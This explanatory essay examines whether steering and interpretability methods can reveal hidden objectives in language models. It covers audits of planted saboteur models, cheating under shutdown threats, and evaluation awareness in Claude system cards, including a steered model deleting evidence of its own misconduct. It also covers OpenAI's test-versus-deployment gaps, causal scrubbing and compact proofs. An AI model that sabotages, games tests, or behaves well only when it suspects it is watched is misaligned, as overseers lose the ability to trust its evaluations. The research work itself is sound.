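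An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model less than 50%. His task was to separate saboteurs from benign models, so he already knew what kind of objective to look for.

The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

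Steering demonstrations usually report averages. Treutlein and colleagues describe no steering demonstration, but one that averaged a disclosed trait over ordinary requests would probably have missed these sabotaging models. On most tests unrelated to Anthropic, their rate of subtle sabotage was no higher than that of the benign models. Some of them also sabotaged code for other users, so steering toward a trait like carefulness on coding tasks might have exposed them, but only if somebody had read the transcripts.

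### Predicting a behaviour and controlling it

If an inspector finds a direction that predicts misconduct, deleting it may not stop the misconduct, because a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it. Suppose a value c determines whether a network cheats, and the network also writes a copy m = c that no later component uses. Then m predicts perfectly whether the network cheats, but deleting it changes nothing. The reverse is also possible. The idle value h₂ in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network predicted nothing but could change the output.

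An unreviewed single-author experiment from 2026 may show the same gap in a language model. Its results are only suggestive, also because a forum's automated moderation rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. The experiment used one small model, Gemma 2 2B, which nobody had trained to cheat. The prompt described the model as on its eighth and last attempt at an impossible coding test, threatened it with shutdown, and mentioned a way to fake a pass.

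The author trained a classifier to recognise cheating from the model's activations as it replied, then subtracted the classifier's direction from the layer 20 activations at every token. The test covered three conditions with 30 to 50 replies each. According to one AI judge, the cheating rate changed by −10, +3 and +7 percentage points, an average of zero. According to a second, it changed by 0, −30 and +2 points. The author estimates an uncertainty of 20 to 25 points for each comparison, so the experiment can rule out a large and consistent reduction but not a moderate one.

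A different direction did change the cheating rate. It came from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents that were or weren't authorised to act, and was added at layer 17, with 100 replies at each steering strength. These are four of the ten results, as percentages of replies that cheated.

| How the model could cheat | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report to a verification service | 20% | 65% | 72% |
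| Changing a setting, first set of stories | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Changing a setting, later set of stories | 34% | 76% | 66% |
| Writing a false database entry | 7% | 12% | 7% |

In seven of the ten results, the model cheated clearly more often when steered up than when steered down, with differences of 14 to 52 points. The model completed a harmless control task every time at every steering strength. The direction had no clear effect on false database entries.

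The author concludes that adding a direction works where subtracting one fails. But the two experiments also used different layers and directions from different sources. Isolating the effect of the edit type would require adding the classifier's direction and deleting the authorization direction. The deletion could also have failed for the reasons suggested by earlier ablation experiments, such as another copy of the signal or compensation by later layers.

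The measurements are also unreliable. In one scenario, the unsteered model cheated in 26% of replies in the main experiment but 80% in the deletion experiment, although the same kind of AI judge scored both. The two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating, and only one of them scored the authorization results.

This experiment illustrates that the direction that predicts cheating well may differ from the one that is useful for reducing it. An inspector who had only the authorization direction would know how to change the cheating rate in several scenarios, but not why the model cheats. The experiment can't show whether steering exposes a hidden objective, because nobody had planted one.

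### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

These success rates may not apply to objectives that arise by accident in ordinary training. *AuditBench* acknowledges that its models may be easier to audit, because fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable subset of its representations. A problem that emerged gradually over a long training run might be spread across more of the model's representations.

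*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supports this concern. One of its methods subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. Standard linear algebra can write the difference as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern, the vector u is the direction it writes to, and the vector v is the direction it reads from. The method keeps only the first term. The paper reports that this isolates the planted behaviour, which means fine-tuning concentrates the change in very few directions.

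Part of that concentration may come from how researchers plant behaviours. *AuditBench* planted each one with an add-on that could change a weight matrix along at most 64 directions, though the matrices have thousands. A real inspector may also have no earlier version of the model without the objective. If planted objectives are more concentrated than natural ones, they should be easier to reach with a single direction, which makes the poor results of honesty steering more notable.

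Planting an objective can also leave accidental clues. In the first version of *AuditBench*, an error in the training data made many of the models write the user's next message at the end of their replies. The researchers found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

In other ways, planted objectives may be harder to find. Researchers trained most of these models to resist questioning, whereas a model that acquires an objective by accident may have had no such training. The audit of the saboteurs was harder than a real one in one respect, because even the two benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs would have stood out immediately next to a released model.

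Planted objectives also vary widely in how hard they are to find. Across the tools in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and all the document-trained models often confessed before the researchers trained them not to. Most of the models trained on examples did not confess reliably even before that training. An objective that arises from rewards would usually have no written description, so the models trained on examples may be the better comparison. *AuditBench* does not favour either type and recommends testing tools on many kinds of model.

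*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* suggests creating test models through a process that could plausibly cause a real problem. Its example is a model that learns to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning and then becomes misaligned more broadly. The rationale is that if the test model and the real one have roughly the same training history, their internal representations should roughly match. This is reasonable, but researchers would still have to check it against a real model with a known problem.

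The objection is about how often audits succeed, so it does not affect the finding that a model can have a concealed objective that some competent auditors miss. There is also some evidence that these tools can find behaviour nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues report that one of their agents found behaviours that Anthropic later described in its assessment of Claude 4, including a tendency they call a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But nobody knows how many others the agent missed, because there is a list to check the results against only when the behaviours were planted.

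## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested before release

AuditBench used steering to search for a behaviour that researchers had planted. Developers also use steering to support the conclusion that a model they are about to release has no serious misbehaviour. They do this because a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model may state it openly, such as by writing that a scenario looks like a test, or represent it internally without mentioning it.

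Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The company explains, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison, that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its behaviour in these scenarios might not resemble its behaviour in a real emergency.

Developers can find a direction v that seems to represent the model's awareness of being tested, steer the model away from it, and repeat the test. If the model then misbehaves more, its good behaviour depended on something that v affects. If it doesn't, the developers have some evidence that it would also behave well in real use. They don't need to know the hidden goal in advance, only the condition that keeps it inactive. But this method would miss a goal that becomes active only under some other condition, such as talking to a particular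 kind of user.

### Fourteen directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the testing report released with the model, described experiments with 14 such vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder. Four of these were features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The researchers picked the other six less systematically, for example by looking for features that were active when the model said it was being tested. These six respond to themes like fantasy or living in a simulation.

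The last four vectors came from pairs of short prompts. For one vector, the researchers took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

They suppressed the vectors at every token and measured how often the model did something misaligned, such as deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Unedited model mentions a test | Misaligned, unedited | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
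|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The honeypots are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often on these prompts, but for most vectors it took misaligned actions in 5% of cases or fewer, and for some it took none.

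For comparison, Anthropic's researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. Shih and colleagues' results for Qwen suggest that such features are a better control than random directions would be. However, the researchers matched the controls in length only to the other autoencoder features, so the controls are less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, which had various lengths.

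One of those four produced the clearest example. In the scenario, company emails reveal that a compliance scan may soon uncover the model's own misconduct, and the model can delete the files without leaving a record. The unedited model refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing a test can influence a reply that never mentions one. But the steered model did not discuss the deletion, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic says the edit may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may simply have impaired its reasoning.

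Another case is harder to explain by impaired reasoning. It comes from a second set of experiments, in which an automated auditor held longer conversations with the model. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, the model used prohibited user data to train another model and wrote that it was violating the policy. Suppressing either of two vectors in these experiments increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The model went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios more often, but it did not start pursuing misaligned goals unprompted, so the experiments uncovered no undisclosed goal.

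### Why Anthropic found the results reassuring

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model had also improved in other ways, because even the most effective edits left it better behaved than Claude Sonnet 4. On the sabotage test, for example, suppression closed only a few points of a gap of more than 40 between the two models.

That comparison supports the conclusion only if the edits removed most of the recognition. If they removed only a small part of it, they would have recovered only a small part of the gap. An experiment on an earlier snapshot of the same model gives the conclusion a little support. The snapshot mentioned tests less often than the final version and misbehaved slightly more. Suppressing almost any of the vectors stopped it mentioning tests entirely, and some edits made it misbehave more than Claude Sonnet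 4 on the honeypots. So the method can expose a lot of misbehaviour in a closely related model. But the snapshot had less awareness to remove, and the same edits may have been too weak for the final version.

Another argument supports a real improvement. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also did better on tests that could easily occur in normal use, where it could not know it was being tested.

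The researchers also checked whether the unedited model uses these features. A successful edit does not establish this, as the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 showed. For 1,000 honeypot replies from the earlier snapshot, they used the activity of the four features that had grown during training to predict whether each reply was misaligned. Among replies that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to play some part in normal behaviour, but most of the variation between replies has other causes.

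### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, using automated audits, tests of agentic misalignment, deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company as reporting modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions from the system prompt, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in the tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use. thezvi says the second hypothesis shouldn't be hard to test.

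According to the same card, steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested, but had little effect on estimates of how often it recognised a test without mentioning it. If those estimates are right, steering mostly changed what the model wrote.

To suppress awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used the same three vectors, derived from contrasting prompts. Suppression increased deception and important omissions slightly more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic described the effect as modest. By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, again with only modest effects on behaviour.

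Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades to two other Claude models, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both new versions voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

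Anthropic also reports a measure for these models that is based on reading their internals without editing them. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

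These percentages don't show whether recognising a test made the model's choices better or worse. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers designed suppression experiments to provide that estimate.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect could now be large in some settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, covers one environment and involves no steering, and peralice calls it very tentative. The setup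 would still be a good test of suppression, because if an edit removes the model's recognition of a test, applying it with the line present should raise Fable 5.2's rate from 7% toward 34%.

### What other developers have measured

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have studied the same problem, and their results challenge the assumption that recognising a test always improves behaviour.

An early result from OpenAI did fit that assumption. In 2025, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on a training method meant to reduce covert misbehaviour. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, they found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated caused some of the reduction. But Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions in artificial scenarios when it treated them as puzzles or capability challenges.

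OpenAI later compared its models' behaviour in tests and in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how researchers ran six models on a test of whether they respect warnings, then looked for similar situations in anonymised logs from the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

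The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions inserted into their input. The test cases only approximately match the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

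This matters for suppression because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose half of a model's runs succeed at the first rate and half at the second, for an average of about 42%, and the model would also succeed 42% of the time if it suspected nothing. Suppressing its awareness would then leave the average unchanged, and a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that awareness had no effect, even though it was changing the outcome of many individual runs.

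OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed sets of tests, observation during training and use, and automated auditors that search for failures. Infobae mentions no experiment in which OpenAI used steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. So the published suppression results discussed here come from one company testing its own models.

### A model whose test behaviour was known

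Nobody could check the results of these experiments on released models, because nobody knows how the models would behave if they didn't suspect a test. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a harmless test-dependent behaviour into a language model. The model was to add type hints (optional notes on the kind of data a piece of Python code expects) when it was being evaluated, but not when it was deployed.

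Researchers first trained a model on documents saying that it writes type hints when it is being tested, and that a certain cue always means it is being tested. They then trained it further to write type hints in evaluation settings. After this training, the model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment.

When the researchers steered the model against evaluation awareness, it behaved as if it were deployed, even with the cue present. They built the steering vector from the original model, before either training step, so they did not need examples of the trained behaviour to find it. This makes the result more relevant to a real audit. It also means that the new behaviour relied on a representation of testing that the model already had, or on one similar enough for the same vector to affect it.

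The study shows that suppression can work, but not how often it would work on behaviour that arose by accident. A narrowly trained habit may be unusually easy to change by steering along a single direction, as the audits of planted objectives suggested. The model had also learned an explicit rule linking tests to type hints, whereas a model that behaves well in tests for several overlapping reasons might need several edits.

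### Three readings of an unchanged result

Suppose a developer suppresses a direction and the model still behaves well. A simple formula shows what may have happened. Let p be the share of runs in which the model recognises a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and m₀ the rate when it does not. Let c be the fraction of that misbehaviour that the model is still capable of carrying out after the edit, so that c is 1 for an undamaged model. The measured rate is then

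M = c × [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

There may be nothing to find, because m₀ is as low as m₁. The model may still recognise the test through another representation, which leaves p high. Or the edit may have degraded the model, which makes c small.

If a model rarely misbehaves after an edit meant to suppress its awareness of being tested, it may have little tendency to misbehave, it may still recognise most tests, or the edit may have damaged its ability to misbehave. These explanations are easy to confuse. Suppose a model always recognises tests, never misbehaves when it does, and would otherwise misbehave 10% of the time. An edit that removed all recognition and did no damage would give a misbehaviour rate of 10%. The rate would be 1% if the model still recognised 90% of the tests, or if the edit removed all recognition but left the model able to carry out only a tenth of the misbehaviour. At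 a true rate of 1%, a set of 100 independent prompts would show no misbehaviour more than a third of the time, which is the same result a model that never misbehaves would give.

Further measurements under the same edit would help to separate these explanations.

| Measurement | Nothing to find | Recognition persists | Model degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate of recognition | Low | High | Either |
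| Difficult but harmless tasks | Normal | Normal | Worse |
| Suppressing more awareness directions together | Still no misbehaviour | Misbehaviour may appear | Probably more damage |
| Behaviour in comparable real cases, without the edit | Good | May be worse | May be worse |

Any estimate of whether the model still recognizes tests has to be independent of the edit. Subtracting v lowers any reading taken along v, whatever the rest of the network does, so a probe along the same direction would always indicate success. The model's own statements are not enough either, as Opus 4.6 showed. Estimates can disagree even for an unedited model. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model mentioned tests more often than its predecessors by one measure and less often by another.

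Anthropic used one method on Sonnet 4.5 that depends neither on a chosen direction nor on the model mentioning the test. It exaggerates whatever changed between an older model and a newer one:

amplified logits = new + α(new − old)

If a token has a logit of 2 in the older model and 3 in the newer one, setting α to 1 raises it to 4. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test but the amplified version did, which suggests that the suspicion was already present in Sonnet 4.5's logits. Amplification could also make a model state a suspicion that was too weak to affect its behaviour. Still, applying it to a steered model might reveal that the model recognises the test even though steering stopped it from saying so.

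The Sonnet 4.5 researchers guarded against degradation by adjusting the steering strength and discarding replies that a classifier marked as garbled. These steps catch nonsense, but a model can write fluently and still fail to notice that an email gives it an opportunity to delete evidence. A harmless task with the same structure would be a better check, for example one where the model must find a maintenance window in the emails and use it to tidy up files. Anthropic says better ways to measure degradation and set the strength would increase confidence in such experiments.

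Anthropic suppressed the vectors in Sonnet 4.5 separately, and it suspects that evaluation awareness is complex and has many dimensions. The model's recognition of a test could be spread over several directions, as refusal is in Gemma, so that each of the 14 edits left most of it intact. Suppressing several directions together would address this redundancy.

A model might misbehave more after a vector meant to represent testing is suppressed because the vector also represents something about ethics. Suppressing it would then make the model behave worse even if the model had never suspected a test. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behaviour, but says it can't rule it out. Even if awareness of testing did improve the model's behaviour, the model wasn't necessarily deceiving anyone, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical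 principles.

Logs of real use give the most direct evidence of how a model behaves outside tests, because they don't require editing the network or assuming where it stores its recognition of being tested. But high-stakes situations are rare in ordinary logs, and the model may recognize a recreated situation as a test. OpenAI warns that models can notice small inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations, and that they get better at this with each generation.

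## What an inspector can ask for beyond a steering demonstration

Anthropic ran its suppression experiments on its own models, but an outside inspector often has to judge evidence from a developer who gains if she is convinced. Suppose two companies want their AI agents to make deals with each other. One company's developer hands over his agent's weights as proof that it will keep its agreements, and steers it along a direction that represents cooperation. He chose the direction, the test inputs and the strength of the edit. The inspector works for the other company, which loses money if the agent breaks an agreement.

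### Agents that can read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a cleaner version of this situation, in which each agent is a program that reads the other's source code before it moves. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program named DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it. Two copies with a large enough length limit cooperate with each other, although about 95% of the roughly 100 computer scientists who heard the puzzle guessed that they would defect.

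A valid proof that a program will cooperate has to account for everything in the code that could change the outcome, including a second goal that could override the first. A steering demonstration doesn't have to account for all of this, as the earlier cooperation example with h₂ showed.

A more trusting program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If its proofs are limited to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because proving that takes more than ten characters. An inspector takes a similar risk if she searches only briefly for a second goal and accepts any agent in which she finds none. DUPOC's rule is safer, but Critch and colleagues point out that it doesn't reward opponents whose "spaghetti code" it can't analyse efficiently. Trained networks are at least as hard to analyse as such code.

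*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends commitment games to players with private information. In its example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. The solution is a commitment device that discloses the information only to players whose own devices meet its conditions. With such devices, the players can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. A developer could have the same worry, since inspectors who can identify a commitment from an agent's weights may also learn how to exploit the agent.

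Both models assume that commitments are fully transparent. Critch and colleagues let each agent see all of the other's true operating procedures, and refer to other researchers' work for partial transparency. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's games, everyone can see the devices, but each player either truthfully discloses all of their private information or discloses none of it.

The developer's offer falls short of this, because the inspector can read every weight and still not know what the agent will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that commitments may be implicit in a network's parameters, and that independently trained agents may not understand each other's. They also note that it is difficult to show that the code a player shares is the code that governs its behaviour. So the inspector needs some way to check that the weights she receives are the ones the developer will deploy.

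### Choosing what to show

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs others and discloses their results selectively. When the sender could profit from selective disclosure and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments he can run, no equilibrium gives the sender the payoff he could have had by binding himself to the public experiment alone.

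A developer can try many steering directions and report only the ones that work. If a meaningless direction has a 5% chance of moving the cooperation score enough to look convincing, a developer who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. The inspector should therefore ask for a record of every direction, layer and strength the developer tried, including the failures. In the maze network, the failed edits pointed toward the corner goal. An honest developer also benefits from providing the record, because an inspector who suspects selective reporting will discount even a good result.

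### How much a clean result is worth

Let U mean that the agent has an undisclosed goal that would break the agreement. Bayes' rule gives the probability of U after the inspector sees a result R:

P(U | R) = P(R | U) × P(U) / [P(R | U) × P(U) + P(R | not U) × P(not U)]

Say she starts at 10%. A goal that stays silent during the demonstration makes no difference to whether steering works, so the two chances of success are equal and she should stay at 10%. Now suppose she has a search that would catch such a goal 60% of the time and would raise a false alarm on 5% of clean agents. If it finds nothing, the probability is

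0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

| Result | Chance if the goal exists | Chance if it doesn't | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering works, goal silent | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Steering works, goal sometimes interferes | 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Search finds nothing | 40% | 95% | 4.5% |
| Two independent searches find nothing | 16% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Search raises an alarm | 60% | 5% | 57% |

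The fourth row applies only if the two searches are independent. If both use the same prompts, the second will probably miss whatever the first one missed, and her estimate should stay near 4.5%.

Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on the deal. Suppose her company gains 3 if the agent keeps the agreement, loses 30 if the agent breaks it, and gains 1 if the company refuses the deal. If q is the probability that the agent breaks the agreement, accepting is better when 3(1 − q) − 30q is more than 1, which means q must be below about 6%. Her estimate of q is still above that threshold after the steering demonstration, but falls below it after the search.

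The 60% is an illustration. The best tool in AuditBench found 58% of the planted behaviours, but that agent always made ten guesses, so the 58% doesn't measure how often it would report a behaviour in a model that had none planted. An inspector can measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate on models with and without planted goals, though these rates may differ for goals that arose by accident.

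### The cost of testing every combination

For the disclosed goal, the inspector can ask the developer to compare the effects of his edit with those of its natural cause, as in the maze experiments. She can also ask him to run conditional co-ablation and to search for independent directions that control the same behaviour. She could try removing every combination of components herself, which would not require knowing any goal in advance.

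This quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form the following numbers of sets.

| Heads removed together | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| 11 | About 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row covers sets of eleven heads because the three name movers and their eight documented backups total eleven. At ten sets per second, testing every triple would take about 14 hours, every set of four about 20 days, and every set of eleven about 30 million years. Conditional co-ablation avoids this exhaustive search, but only because the analyst starts from components she already knows.

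An inspector also needs more than a single number from each test. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the removal of single heads in GPT-2 Small and concludes that neither an effect nor the lack of one can be trusted without further checks. The researcher has to check that the code removes the intended head, use a measure that isn't already at its floor or ceiling, and compare the head with matched controls on data not used to select it. With 487,344 triples, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would produce about 487 spurious findings. Even an exhaustive search that sets components to zero will miss h₂ if h₂ is already zero on every test input.

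### Causal scrubbing

Instead of trying every combination, an inspector can make the developer state what he thinks the whole computation is and then test that statement. This is the idea behind *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and others introduced in 2022. The researcher writes down which parts of the network produce a behaviour and how they depend on each other. She then reruns the network with new values for everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant, taking each value from the network's run on another input. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the final step as a comparison of average losses:

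ΔL = average loss after scrubbing − average loss of the intact network

A large increase means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the hypothesis limits which interventions to make, so causal scrubbing needs fewer interventions than other methods.

The earlier max(a, b) network shows what scrubbing adds. Suppose both signals are 1 on the same half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the developer claims that only a matters. Setting b to zero doesn't change the output. Scrubbing replaces b with its value from a random input. On a quarter of inputs, a is 0 but b becomes 1, so the output wrongly rises to 1. The inspector learns that the claim is false and that b carries a copy of a.

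An undisclosed goal is harder to catch by scrubbing. If h₂ equals 1 on one input in 10,000, scrubbing it changes the cooperation score on only about two inputs in 10,000, so the average loss hardly moves. The inspector would do better to look at the largest changes as well as the average.

Causal scrubbing has mostly shown that current explanations are incomplete. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, one commenter cites causal scrubbing results as evidence that no explanation yet accounts for more than about 20–50% of what it is meant to explain. The commenter also says that these explanations cover only tiny parts of a model.

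### What a feature dictionary leaves unexplained

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to much larger systems, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The features add up to an approximation ĥ of the activation h, leaving an error e that no feature accounts for:

h = ĥ + e

unexplained share = average of |e|² / average of |h − mean of h|²

Even a small unexplained share can leave a large error. The share is computed from squared lengths, so if activations typically lie 100 units from their mean and the autoencoder leaves 1% unexplained, the error is typically 10 units long. A signal like h₂ could lie entirely within e, and an inspector who reads only the features would never see it. She should ask what share is unexplained at every layer, and what happens to the agent's behaviour when the features replace the original activations.

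*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes the second measurement on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. Fidelity is 1 if replacing an MLP layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction doesn't raise the loss, and 0 if it raises the loss as much as deleting the layer. Fidelity fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. For example, if deleting the last layer raised the loss from 2 to 3, using the reconstruction would still raise it to 2.87. This crosscoder had just 1,536 features, so a larger one might do better.

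The features an inspector reads can also change when the meaning of the input stays the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a sentence whose main features concerned growing a pathogen. After a word was replaced with a synonym, they concerned workplace culture. An auditor who relied on these features would have let the request through.

The tests covered five families of models, the largest of them Gemma 2 2B, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after each rewording. In GPT-2's worst layer, replacing one word left about 8 of the original features among the strongest 20, and rewording the whole sentence left about 2. In Gemma the figures were about 15 and 10. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's predicted next word changed after 21% of the one-word replacements.

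Ladner and Althoff also calculate guaranteed limits on an autoencoder's error for all activations in a region around a sentence. Errors were larger in later layers of GPT-2, arguably too large for the features to mean much. Training the autoencoder with the guarantee in mind lowered the limit by about 90% at one layer. Their verifier handles each layer separately and does not scale to a full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about attention from one input to a bounded set of inputs around it. These guarantees apply only near tested inputs, and the context that activates an undisclosed goal may be far from all of those inputs.

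### Compact proofs

A *compact proof* uses an explanation of a network to guarantee how well it performs across a whole distribution of inputs, with less computation than running the network on all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved such guarantees for 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and returns the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next one down, and copies what it attends to.

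The proof assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. If the developer explains only h₁ in the cooperation score, 2·h₁ − 5·h₂, and h₁ is 1, the inspector may know only that h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The worst case is then a score of −3, so she can't prove that the agent will cooperate. She can discover this without finding the input that activates h₂ or knowing what h₂ is for. But the failed proof wouldn't show that the agent has a second goal, because any part that nobody understands has the same effect.

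Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. These are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each fully | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of how the model works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses the head | 2 million | 63.3% |
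| The same simplification with cruder error limits | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The true accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantee falls because the proof can't rule out that small errors all push in the worst direction. In a deeper network these worst cases compound. If every layer can double the error it receives and add 0.01 of its own, the limit on the error after 12 layers is about 41, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

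This is the main reason compact proofs haven't reached large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, instead of writing one by hand for every model. For the 33-million-parameter story model, its limits are meaningful only within a single MLP layer. Across the full model, they are too loose to guarantee anything. The paper also reports early signs that feature interactions could help detect sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

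Even partial proofs can be useful for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it, by how short a proof it supports and how tight a bound that proof gives. But a guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it could easily hold even if the network had another goal that was active on one input in 10,000. An inspector would need a guarantee about the worst outcome as well as the average, and someone would first have to define "keeps its agreements" in mathematical terms.

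### Can interpretability certify a model?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspector could find. Researchers disagree about how much assurance interpretability can provide in less adversarial cases.

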